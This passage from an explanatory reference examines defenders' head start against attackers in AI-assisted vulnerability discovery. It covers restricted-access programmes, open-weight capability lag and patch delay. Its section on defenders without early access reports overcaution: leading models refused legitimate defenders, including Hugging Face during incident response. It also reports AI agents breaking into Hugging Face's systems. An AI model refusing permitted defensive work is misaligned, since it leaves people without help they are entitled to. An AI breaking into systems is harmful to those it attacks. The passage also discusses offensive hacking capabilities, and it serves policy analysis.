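Some of this agreement is to be expected, because some bugs are easier to see and human reviewers would agree on those too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree "too much" only relative to a chosen baseline for independence. Still, Paina and colleagues found that the agents' discoveries differed systematically from the maintainers' fixes, even within one type of bug. Agents reported more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some supported kind of input. People who use the software are therefore still useful for finding bugs. The study covered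 ordinary bugs, not security flaws in particular, and left out languages such as C, in which the Linux kernel is mostly written.

Studies of security flaws find more variety between runs. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same model shared between 35 and 83 per cent of their confirmed flaws, depending on the model. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each scan five times. Of 158 findings that matched a conventional scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs, but half of the 161 other reports appeared only once. Some of those may be false alarms. The study comes from Snyk, which sells the conventional scanner.

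Mixing models helps. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 known flaws. Four runs of the best model found 65, while one run each of the four leading models would find 68 on average. Twelve runs spread over three cheaper models found 70, for about half the price of the four runs of the best model. But when the models also received background notes on the code, every model found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. The test also told the models which files to examine. AISLE, the company that ran the test, included only flaws that its own AI system had already discovered, so the test can't measure blind spots that all current AI systems share.

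Attackers use these models too. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now says that anyone who finds a bug with AI should treat it as public knowledge. Tarreau (2026) proposed this wording in *Documentation* because the kernel's security team kept seeing several researchers find the same bug, often on the same day.

Such overlap is bad for secrecy, but it can help defenders who search first. If both sides' models readily find the same flaws, the defenders' list will include many that attackers would use. Rare flaws are harder to deal with. Paina and colleagues describe a stable core of bugs that turn up repeatedly, plus an endless supply of rare ones. An attacker who runs a model often enough may find a rare flaw that no defender has seen.

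### Sorting the real tasks

Real defensive work rarely fits one of the three cases exactly, and the same job can change category with the circumstances.

| Task | Closest case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a particular flaw | Best shot | One discovery is enough |
| Finding every flaw an attacker could use | Weakest link | One missed flaw can let the attacker in |
| Writing a fix | Best shot | One good patch serves everyone with that version |
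| Installing it on separate machines | Total effort | Each installation removes one target |
| Installing it on connected machines | Weakest link | One open machine can expose the others |
| Reporting an outbreak | Best shot, then total effort | One report can raise the alarm, but measuring the spread takes many |
| Isolating the infected | Total effort, then weakest link | Each isolated case slows the spread, but one missed case can restart it |

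Scattered defenders are well suited to finding a single flaw, because they can search without asking anyone's permission. Finding every flaw is much harder, and adding searchers helps only to the extent that they notice different things.

One capable person can write a fix, but someone with the authority to accept it must do so. The Linux kernel documentation encourages people who report a bug to send a tested fix, which saves the maintainers time even if it is wrong, but the maintainers of the affected code must still accept it. AI can increase the number of people who write fixes without increasing the number of maintainers.

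More patch authors may not add much variety either. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two that exactly one model repaired. The study included quite small and old models, so its success rates are out of date, but it gives little reason to expect a second model to repair what the first could not.

The process from discovering a flaw to installing its fix is also roughly as strong as its weakest link. If only half the owners install a fix, about half the machines remain exposed, and more searchers would hardly change that.

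A group of attackers seldom depends on its weakest member. Chowdhury and Topolyan modelled a group of defenders who are only as strong as their weakest member against a group of attackers who need only one good attempt. When all members have the same stakes, one attacker does all the attacking.

Varian also modelled one defender against one attacker, assuming that the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender has to make as much effort as it can. An AI tool that halved both sides' costs would leave this comparison unchanged, so equal access need not favour the attacker. But when there are many connected defenders, the attacker can pick the one whose protection costs the most relative to its value.

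### Why neglect spreads

Besides leaving a way in, careless owners can make it less worthwhile for other people to be careful. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found in *Interdependent Security* that identical actors often settle into one of two stable outcomes, in which either everyone invests in protection or nobody does.

The working version of Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) uses two airlines as its example. Each can pay 95 to screen its passengers' bags for bombs. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a bag it accepted itself, an expected loss of 100. It also exposes the other airline to a 20 per cent chance of the same loss through transferred bags, which nobody checks again.

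Screening costs an airline 95. It reduces the airline's expected loss by 100 if the other airline also screens, but by only 80 if the other does not, since in a fifth of cases a transferred bomb would destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to. Each pays 95 when both screen, but can expect to lose 280 when neither does.

Suppose two actors each face a chance *p* of a loss *L* from their own neglect and a chance *q* of the same loss from the other's. Protection is then worth *pL* to each actor if the other is careful and *pL*(1 − *q*) if not. When protection costs an amount between these two values, it is stable for both actors to protect themselves and also for neither to do so.

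Kunreuther and Heal expect a worse problem in computer networks, because an intruder in one computer may reach all the others, whereas one bag can destroy only one plane. With *k* unprotected neighbours, protection is worth *pL*(1 − *q*)^*k*, which falls towards zero as *k* grows. With the airline figures, an investment worth 100 when all neighbours are protected would be worth only about 13 when nine are unprotected.

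The argument assumes that a second disaster adds nothing to the first. That is reasonable if an intruder encrypts an organisation's files and the organisation loses everything. But if each intruder steals a little more money, the losses add up, and an organisation gains just as much from closing its own entrance whatever its neighbours do. An organisation can also check what arrives from its neighbours, whereas the airlines in the example do not.

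Other kinds of protection create different incentives. When other people are vaccinated, each person has less need to be, so some people get vaccinated and others don't. A visible burglar alarm sends the burglar to a neighbour's house. Hidden car-tracking devices protect everybody, because thieves can't tell which cars have them, but the owners who install them receive less than a tenth of the benefit. An attacker who uses AI to look for easy targets may pass over a well-defended company for a weaker one, as a burglar passes over a house with an alarm. That would give every company more reason to protect itself, including those that can't afford to.

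### Remedies, and who still does the work

**Liability** makes people pay for the harm that their neglect causes others. For total-effort tasks, Varian would put the cost on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. This fails for a weakest-link task, which needs care from everyone, because people who expect full compensation have no reason to be careful. For those tasks he recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it pay. Buterin's proposal to hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable would fit this rule if it spared owners who had installed the available fixes. The work stays decentralised, since owners decide how to meet the standard. But somebody has to prove where an attack came from, and in 2002 Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a court had held one party liable for another's losses because the first had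 not invested in protection.

**Subsidies** also leave the work with the owners, although somebody has to raise the money and decide who gets it. In the airline example, a subsidy of more than 15 would persuade one airline to screen whatever the other does, and the second would then follow without any payment. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, call the smallest group that can start such a chain the minimum critical coalition, and show that it is also the cheapest to subsidise. Suppose ten connected computers face the same risks and protection costs 50 for each. Once six are protected, protection is worth about 51 to each of the other four, so their owners buy it too. If only five were protected, it would be worth about 41 to each of the rest, and their owners would not buy it. A government with a small budget would therefore do better to protect enough machines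 in one network to start the chain than to spread the same number of grants across many networks.

**Insurance** can reward careful customers with lower premiums, but each insurer normally covers its own customers' losses no matter who caused them, so it has no reason to reward care that protects another insurer's customers. Kunreuther and Heal note that a single insurer covering everyone would have that reason. Owners would still do the protective work, but one organisation would set the premiums that encourage it.

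An association can achieve something similar by refusing to deal with careless outsiders. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade body could require bag screening, and that its members could refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. Companies could likewise refuse network connections from suppliers who don't fix known security flaws. Members keep control of their own systems, though a small supplier may find the entry requirements too expensive.

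**Automatic updates** give up more decentralisation than the other remedies. They require almost no effort from owners and replace thousands of separate decisions with one made by the software's supplier, which helps greatly with a weakest-link task. But they can also spread a compromised update widely. If the XZ Utils backdoor had reached the stable versions of Debian and Fedora, ordinary updates would have installed it on people's machines however careful they were. Suppliers can limit this danger by updating a few machines first and watching for trouble, but the remaining machines then stay exposed for longer to the flaws being fixed. Owners also still have to restart their machines after a kernel update.

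## How releases are delayed, and how long the lead lasts

Grants, liability rules and automatic updates take time to work, and old software takes time to repair. A volunteer who reviews patches at weekends may gain more from a head start of a few months than from a better tool that attackers receive on the same day. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai restricted access to models with strong hacking abilities to give defenders a head start. The companies gave access to different people, and Z.ai's restriction lasted only two weeks.

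### Anthropic's chosen partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written attacks exploiting many of them without human guidance.

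Anthropic instead shared the model with defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme.

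On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic picked organisations whose code many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, because a repair by one such organisation protects everyone who installs it.

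A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public got Fable 5, with safeguards that stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking or sensitive biological questions. Existing users of Mythos Preview got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic was now selling the model to anyone, while withholding help with a few dangerous subjects.

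In June the US government issued an export-control directive that, in Anthropic's words, required it "to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5". SC Media reported that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards, and cited a Reuters report that CISA began scanning government systems with Mythos soon afterwards. By Anthropic's description, the directive also applied to approved defenders, so any time they spent without Mythos 5 shortened their lead. Defenders who use a hosted model can lose access suddenly for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

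By August, Anthropic had found a way for more defenders to benefit from Claude Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model freely. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can therefore have Mythos 5 scan code they own and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask it for an attack. Security companies are building the model into their own products on the same principle. The arrangement still depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used code would help an attacker.

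On 6 October Anthropic launched a three-tier verification programme in which security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work. Glasswing's members moved into one of the tiers.

### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI started earlier and admitted more people. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's strongest model for security work. A request to find the weaknesses in a program could come from its programmer or from an attacker, so filters that stop attackers also hinder programmers. Trusted Access relaxes the filters for people who prove who they are.

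OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced on 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, that the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview at the time. OpenAI argued that no company should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on objective checks, automated where possible. Yet it gave its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

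An identity check shows who a person is but not what they intend to do, so OpenAI also monitors how people use its models. It warned that customers who want none of their data retained may face limits.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access on 10 August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters on OpenAI's general models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. Members of both tiers must accept monitoring, limits on use and legal declarations. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

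The gap between the tiers is large for advanced work. In OpenAI's own test, which included requests to build chains of attacks or bypass a login, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of the requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its normal filters and 2 per cent with Daybreak Blue. Under later terms, OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from businesses and other organisations, so an independent researcher can apply only for Blue. Those terms also require a separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

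Approved organisations may not pass their access on to customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* (2026) describes a separate partner programme that allows companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco to do this by building OpenAI's capabilities into their products. The two American schemes have grown more alike. Anthropic began with a list of invited organisations and now takes applications, while OpenAI began with wide access and now reserves its strongest models for approved organisations.

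### Z.ai's two-week hold

Z.ai, the international brand of Zhipu, normally publishes its models' weights. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that both use the same base model, and that Z.ai attributed the claimed gains to post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text.

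Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments, and that maintainers could ask Z.ai to scan their projects. Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

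Z.ai held back only the downloadable file of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, customers could already use the model through Z.ai's servers and its paid coding plan. Z.ai kept control of that use, so the delay postponed its loss of control more than anyone's first use of the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's ongoing requirement that organisations register to use their most capable models.

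Two weeks is also very little time for the work involved. The private mailing list for Linux distributors allows at most two weeks' warning for a single flaw, and Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers measure the capability lag by giving an open-weight model the same tests as older closed models, finding the closed model whose results it matches, and counting the months between their release dates. Three organisations have done this for security skills.

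The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, unrelated to the cybersecurity agency CISA) reported its tests of GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Kumari (2026) reports CAISI's later finding on GLM-5.3 in the news article *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running record in *Open-weight models*.

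| Who measured | What they tested | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Security, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Short security tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Security | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Security | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
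| Epoch AI | Security | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | All subjects | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

Some of the spread comes from task length. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as working out what a compiled program does. AISI ran 70 of them, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. For the longer test, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as the older Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far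 fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The simulated networks had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

The tests also cover different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* says its security index combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into an attack. An open model good at spotting flaws but weak at exploiting them would look further behind on this index than on AISI's wider set of tasks.

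Sudden jumps at the frontier probably matter most. Epoch AI puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. After a jump that large, a small difference in an open model's score can change its measured lag by months. For example, an open model released in mid-August that just matched Mythos Preview, from April, would have a lag of four months. If it scored slightly lower, the best closed models it could match would be from February, and its lag would be six months. CAISI and Epoch AI may therefore disagree less about GLM-5.3 than their estimates of four months and six to seven months suggest.

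It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a shorter lag for security in 2026 than in 2025, but over roughly the same period Epoch AI's average lag for all subjects grew from about three months to four. The figures also don't show whether open models lag less in security than in general. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did, while Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models lag more in security.

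AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Each lag is the age of a capability when an open model matched it. Defenders who plan around the average lag could be unprepared if a single open model catches up sooner.

### From Glasswing to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 quickly caught up with Mythos Preview on at least one important test, ExploitBench. The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

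The gap had been wide two months earlier. When CAISI ran ExploitBench with partial credit for incomplete attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points and Mythos Preview earned 57.2 per cent. Before GLM-5.3 appeared, Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working attacks. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so it seems to have closed much of the gap without repeating the long and expensive first stage of training.

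ExploitBench does not measure how well a model finds new flaws, because the model is told where the flaw is. Anthropic therefore had researchers look for unknown ones. In one experiment, GLM-5.3 worked over the course of a day, with less than an hour of direction from a person. It found several new flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. On Anthropic's own harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in only 4 per cent of 100 tasks, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but it said its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

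If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released the weights of GLM-5.3 on about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. CAISI described GLM-5.3 as a released model on 17 September, so the gap was at most 163 days. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Z.ai came close to Mythos less than three months after that forecast, though one company's result doesn't prove a forecast about many companies wrong.

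The 143 days apply only to the first partners. Other defenders had much less time, if attackers' first use is counted from 28 August.

| Defenders | First access to a Mythos model | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April, and several weeks earlier for many | 143 days or more |
| Organisations added in June | 2 June at the earliest | 87 days at most |
| Enterprise customers scanning their code | 21 August | 7 days |
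| Defenders who use only open-weight models | None | 0 days |

If a criminal used GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers from launch day, every lead is two weeks shorter, and the Enterprise customers started a week after the criminal. The leads would also be shorter if a criminal had stolen a Glasswing account, but longer if criminals were slow to learn. GLM-5.3 was still the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's security index in mid-October, so no later open release had worsened the defenders' position by then.

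### When leaders' better models protect everyone else

By the time GLM-5.3's weights were due, Glasswing's members no longer had exclusive access to the abilities of Mythos Preview, but they already had a newer model, Mythos 5, to search with. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this pattern.

Suppose a developer spends an amount *i* on computation for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines the resulting performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

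Rising efficiency has two effects. It lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the **access effect**). It also raises the performance that a given budget buys, so those already ahead advance further (the **performance effect**).

Suppose a model needs 100 units of effective computation before it can write working attacks. A leading company can afford 100 units today, a smaller company 10 and a hobbyist 1. If efficiency rises tenfold every two years, the smaller company reaches 100 after two years, when the leader has 1,000. The hobbyist reaches 100 after four years, when the leader has 10,000. All three eventually get the dangerous ability, but the leader always has ten times as much effective computation as the smaller company.

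Pilz and colleagues think leaders could use that advantage to protect others, for instance by finding flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works only while better performance still brings better defence. If performance above 1,000 units makes no practical difference, the smaller company catches up after four years, and the leader's only remaining advantage is that it can run more copies. In some fields the advantage may never help much. For example, a model that understands proteins extremely well may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

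Releasing weights also lets people use models they could not afford to train. In the example, the hobbyist has to wait four years to train a dangerous model but can download the smaller company's model after two. Stolen weights would have the same effect.

In software, the leading models still seem to have some advantage. Z.ai's own figures, reported in Axios, put GLM-5.3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building attacks, though ahead of both at finding known flaws. But an attacker with a weaker model may still find a rare flaw, of the kind Paina and colleagues describe, that the leading models missed. For this lead to help the defenders who most need protection, they also need access to the leading model, or at least to the repairs that come from it.

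### Defenders who wait outside

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, which would be one in a thousand of those needing access even if the total were only 200,000. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

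How much organisations without early access lose by waiting depends on whose software they run. A small hospital that uses Linux benefits when the Linux Foundation finds and fixes a flaw, provided the hospital installs the update. But no Glasswing member is likely to examine the hospital's booking system, which a local contractor wrote ten years ago. If the contractor relies on open-weight models, it gets a tool like Mythos on the same day as attackers.

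Excluded defenders have alternatives. Semgrep compared models at finding one common type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 39 per cent with a simple instruction, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. The best Claude model scored 37. GPT-5.5 reached 61 per cent inside a Semgrep tool that points models at the likeliest places. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one set of programs, but it suggests that a small firm can do useful work with a model anyone can get, if somebody supplies good tools. Open models are also cheaper, for criminals as well as defenders. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

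In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing open models. According to Axios, Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. Investigators have to study an attacker's code and methods, and a filter may be unable to distinguish that from planning an attack. GLM-5.2 is an open model, and Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so it did not need anyone's permission.

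In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that tests AI models, called this overstated. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He said a hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

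In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks it received, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals worries Papadatos, but it also made the model useful to Hugging Face. An open model that refused more would still offer limited protection, since people who have its weights can remove its safeguards.

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that safeguards can fail a legitimate defender when it most needs help, but weaker evidence for Delangue's larger claim. Hugging Face employs specialists who can set up a large model and interpret its results during a crisis, and few hospitals do. It also used the model to investigate an intrusion that had already happened, which is quite different from fending off millions of others. Papadatos's comparison of the gang and the hospital is fair, but withholding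 open models would not make the hospital any faster and would have left Hugging Face without the help it got.

Vetted access could have met the same need if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI introduced about a month after the break-in, covers incident response. But OpenAI reviews each application before granting access, so an organisation that first applies during an attack will have to wait.

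## When a lead is long enough: a model of delay and repair

Project Glasswing's first partners had a lead of at least 143 days, if attackers' first use is dated from the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Whether that is long enough depends on what defenders have to finish in that time. Finding and repairing a flaw may take weeks, but installing the repair on most of the systems that need it can take years. Much of the disagreement over delaying access is about whether defenders can ever finish this work.

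### Buying time, adapting, or denying access

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from the contrast between frontier models, which cost more to train every year, and existing capabilities, which keep getting cheaper. Governments can keep track of the frontier because only a few companies can afford it. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, soon becomes affordable to many more people. Toner thinks it often takes only a couple of years for a capability to move from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip.

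She compares this with an imaginary world in which building a small nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects any permanent attempt to keep a fixed AI capability from spreading to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

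But Toner accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that current defences would not reliably stop them. She therefore wants societies to use the adaptation buffer, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, plan how to recover from large attacks, and help power and water companies rework their security. She is not an expert in computer security or biology and offers these only as sketches. Many of these measures need no AI, so defenders without access to a restricted model could start on them too.

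Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, so that it ends later, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities, so that it starts earlier. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help.

The weak point is that the buffer may be too short, as Toner concedes. She wrote of a lag of months or years, but the lags that testers measured for security in 2026 were about four to seven months, which is little time to change how every water company works. She also concedes that a new technique could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. Something similar happened in August 2026, when Z.ai greatly improved on GLM-5.2 without changing its base model.

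Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already set out what defenders could do with such a period. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as given. They compare it to preparing for a warmer climate rather than cutting emissions. Societies can intervene before someone uses the capability in a harmful way, before the attempt succeeds, and before wider damage follows.

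| Intervention | What it reduces | Theft of weapon designs through deceptive emails | Attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful attempts | Make staff contact details harder to find | Cooperate across borders to prosecute attackers |
| Defence | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Train staff and limit who can open sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair flaws |
| Remedy | The damage after it succeeds | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

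Bernardi and colleagues want societies to identify risks, choose responses, carry them out, measure the results and begin again. They call the capacity to keep doing this resilience. They recommend releasing models in stages to give people more time to adapt, and using the best models to repair flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. They say adaptation can stall because people don't know what to do, institutions lack the money or skill to do it, or countries fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers became widely understood.

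In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang don't expect adaptation to be enough for the worst threats. They would spread a technology widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They would therefore restrict AI that can engineer diseases or attack critical infrastructure.

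For infrastructure, the main reason Hendrycks and colleagues give is "patch lag". Some systems can't stop running for an update. Others use programs whose makers have gone out of business, or need old software to work with other equipment. Such systems can stay open to attack for years or even decades. They make an exception for software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser.

They would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states in three ways. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. Each sale or move would need a licence, and chips would stop working in a country where they aren't authorised. Developers would guard model weights against theft and leaks, and AI companies would use safeguards that detect and block misuse.

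Toner is open to all three measures, but she doubts they can deny terrorists a fixed capability for long. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running a downloaded model on eight. GLM-5.3 strengthens her objection, since anyone can now download it and its hacking skills are close to those of Mythos Preview. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably reply that Z.ai should never have published it. They hope that China will come to see a shared interest in keeping advanced AI chips from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear material.

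Toner has found that many people who argue for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which she also supports. That delay is long enough only if defenders can finish most of their repairs before it ends.

### A simple model

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and none of these authors proposed it. It has three quantities, all in days:

- *L* is the lead;
- *s* is the time defenders need to find a flaw and produce a fix, starting from their first use of the new AI model;
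- *h* is the half-life of uninstalled fixes, meaning the time in which half of the systems that still need the fix install it.

Every system is exposed until day *s*. After that, exposure halves every *h* days. If attackers gain the capability after the fix exists, so that *L* is greater than *s*, exposure when they arrive is:

2^(−(*L* − *s*)/*h*)

It also matters how long systems stay open afterwards. Exposure-time adds up the exposure on each day from the attackers' arrival onwards. One day with every system open counts as one day, and so do two days with half of them open. A quantity that halves every *h* days adds up to its starting value times *h*/ln 2, or about 1.44*h*. The exposure-time still to come when attackers arrive is therefore:

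2^(−(*L* − *s*)/*h*) × *h*/ln 2

With no lead, all systems are open for the first *s* days and the decline begins only then, so exposure-time is *s* + *h*/ln 2.

Suppose the lead is 150 days and finding and fixing the flaw takes 60, which leaves 90 days for installation. If *h* is 30 days, exposure halves three times and stands at 12.5 per cent when attackers arrive. Exposure-time is 5 days, compared with 103 with no lead. If *h* is 358 days, 90 days is only a quarter of a half-life. Exposure is still 84 per cent when attackers arrive, and exposure-time falls only from 576 days to 434.

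The leads that different defenders had over GLM-5.3 give these results, again with 60 days to find and fix the flaw:

| Lead | Who had it | Exposure if *h* = 30 | Exposure-time | Exposure if *h* = 358 | Exposure-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | Defenders with only open-weight models | 100% | 103 days | 100% | 576 days |
| 7 days | Anthropic's Enterprise customers | 100% | 96 days | 100% | 569 days |
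| 87 days at most | Organisations that joined Glasswing in June | 54% | 23 days | 95% | 490 days |
| 143 days or more | First Glasswing partners | 15% | 6 days | 85% | 440 days |

### Where the half-lives come from

Kumari's news article *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (2026) took the 358-day figure from a report by IBM and Red Hat, which credited a separate study. The figure appears in *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) by Veracode, which sells tools that scan software for flaws. Researchers at the Cyentia Institute analysed scans from Veracode's customers. Half of the flaws in third-party components, mostly open-source libraries that developers build into their own programs, remained after 358 days. For flaws of all kinds, half remained after 243 days.

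Third-party flaws take longer to fix partly because libraries depend on other libraries. Updating one deep in the chain may break the library that relies on it, and the developer then has to rewrite code. The work is also expensive when everyone does it separately. Kumari reports an estimate by IBM and Red Hat for a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool, in which repairing 285,000 applications one by one would take 5.7 million hours of engineers' time and cost $712.5 million, or about 20 hours and $2,500 per application.

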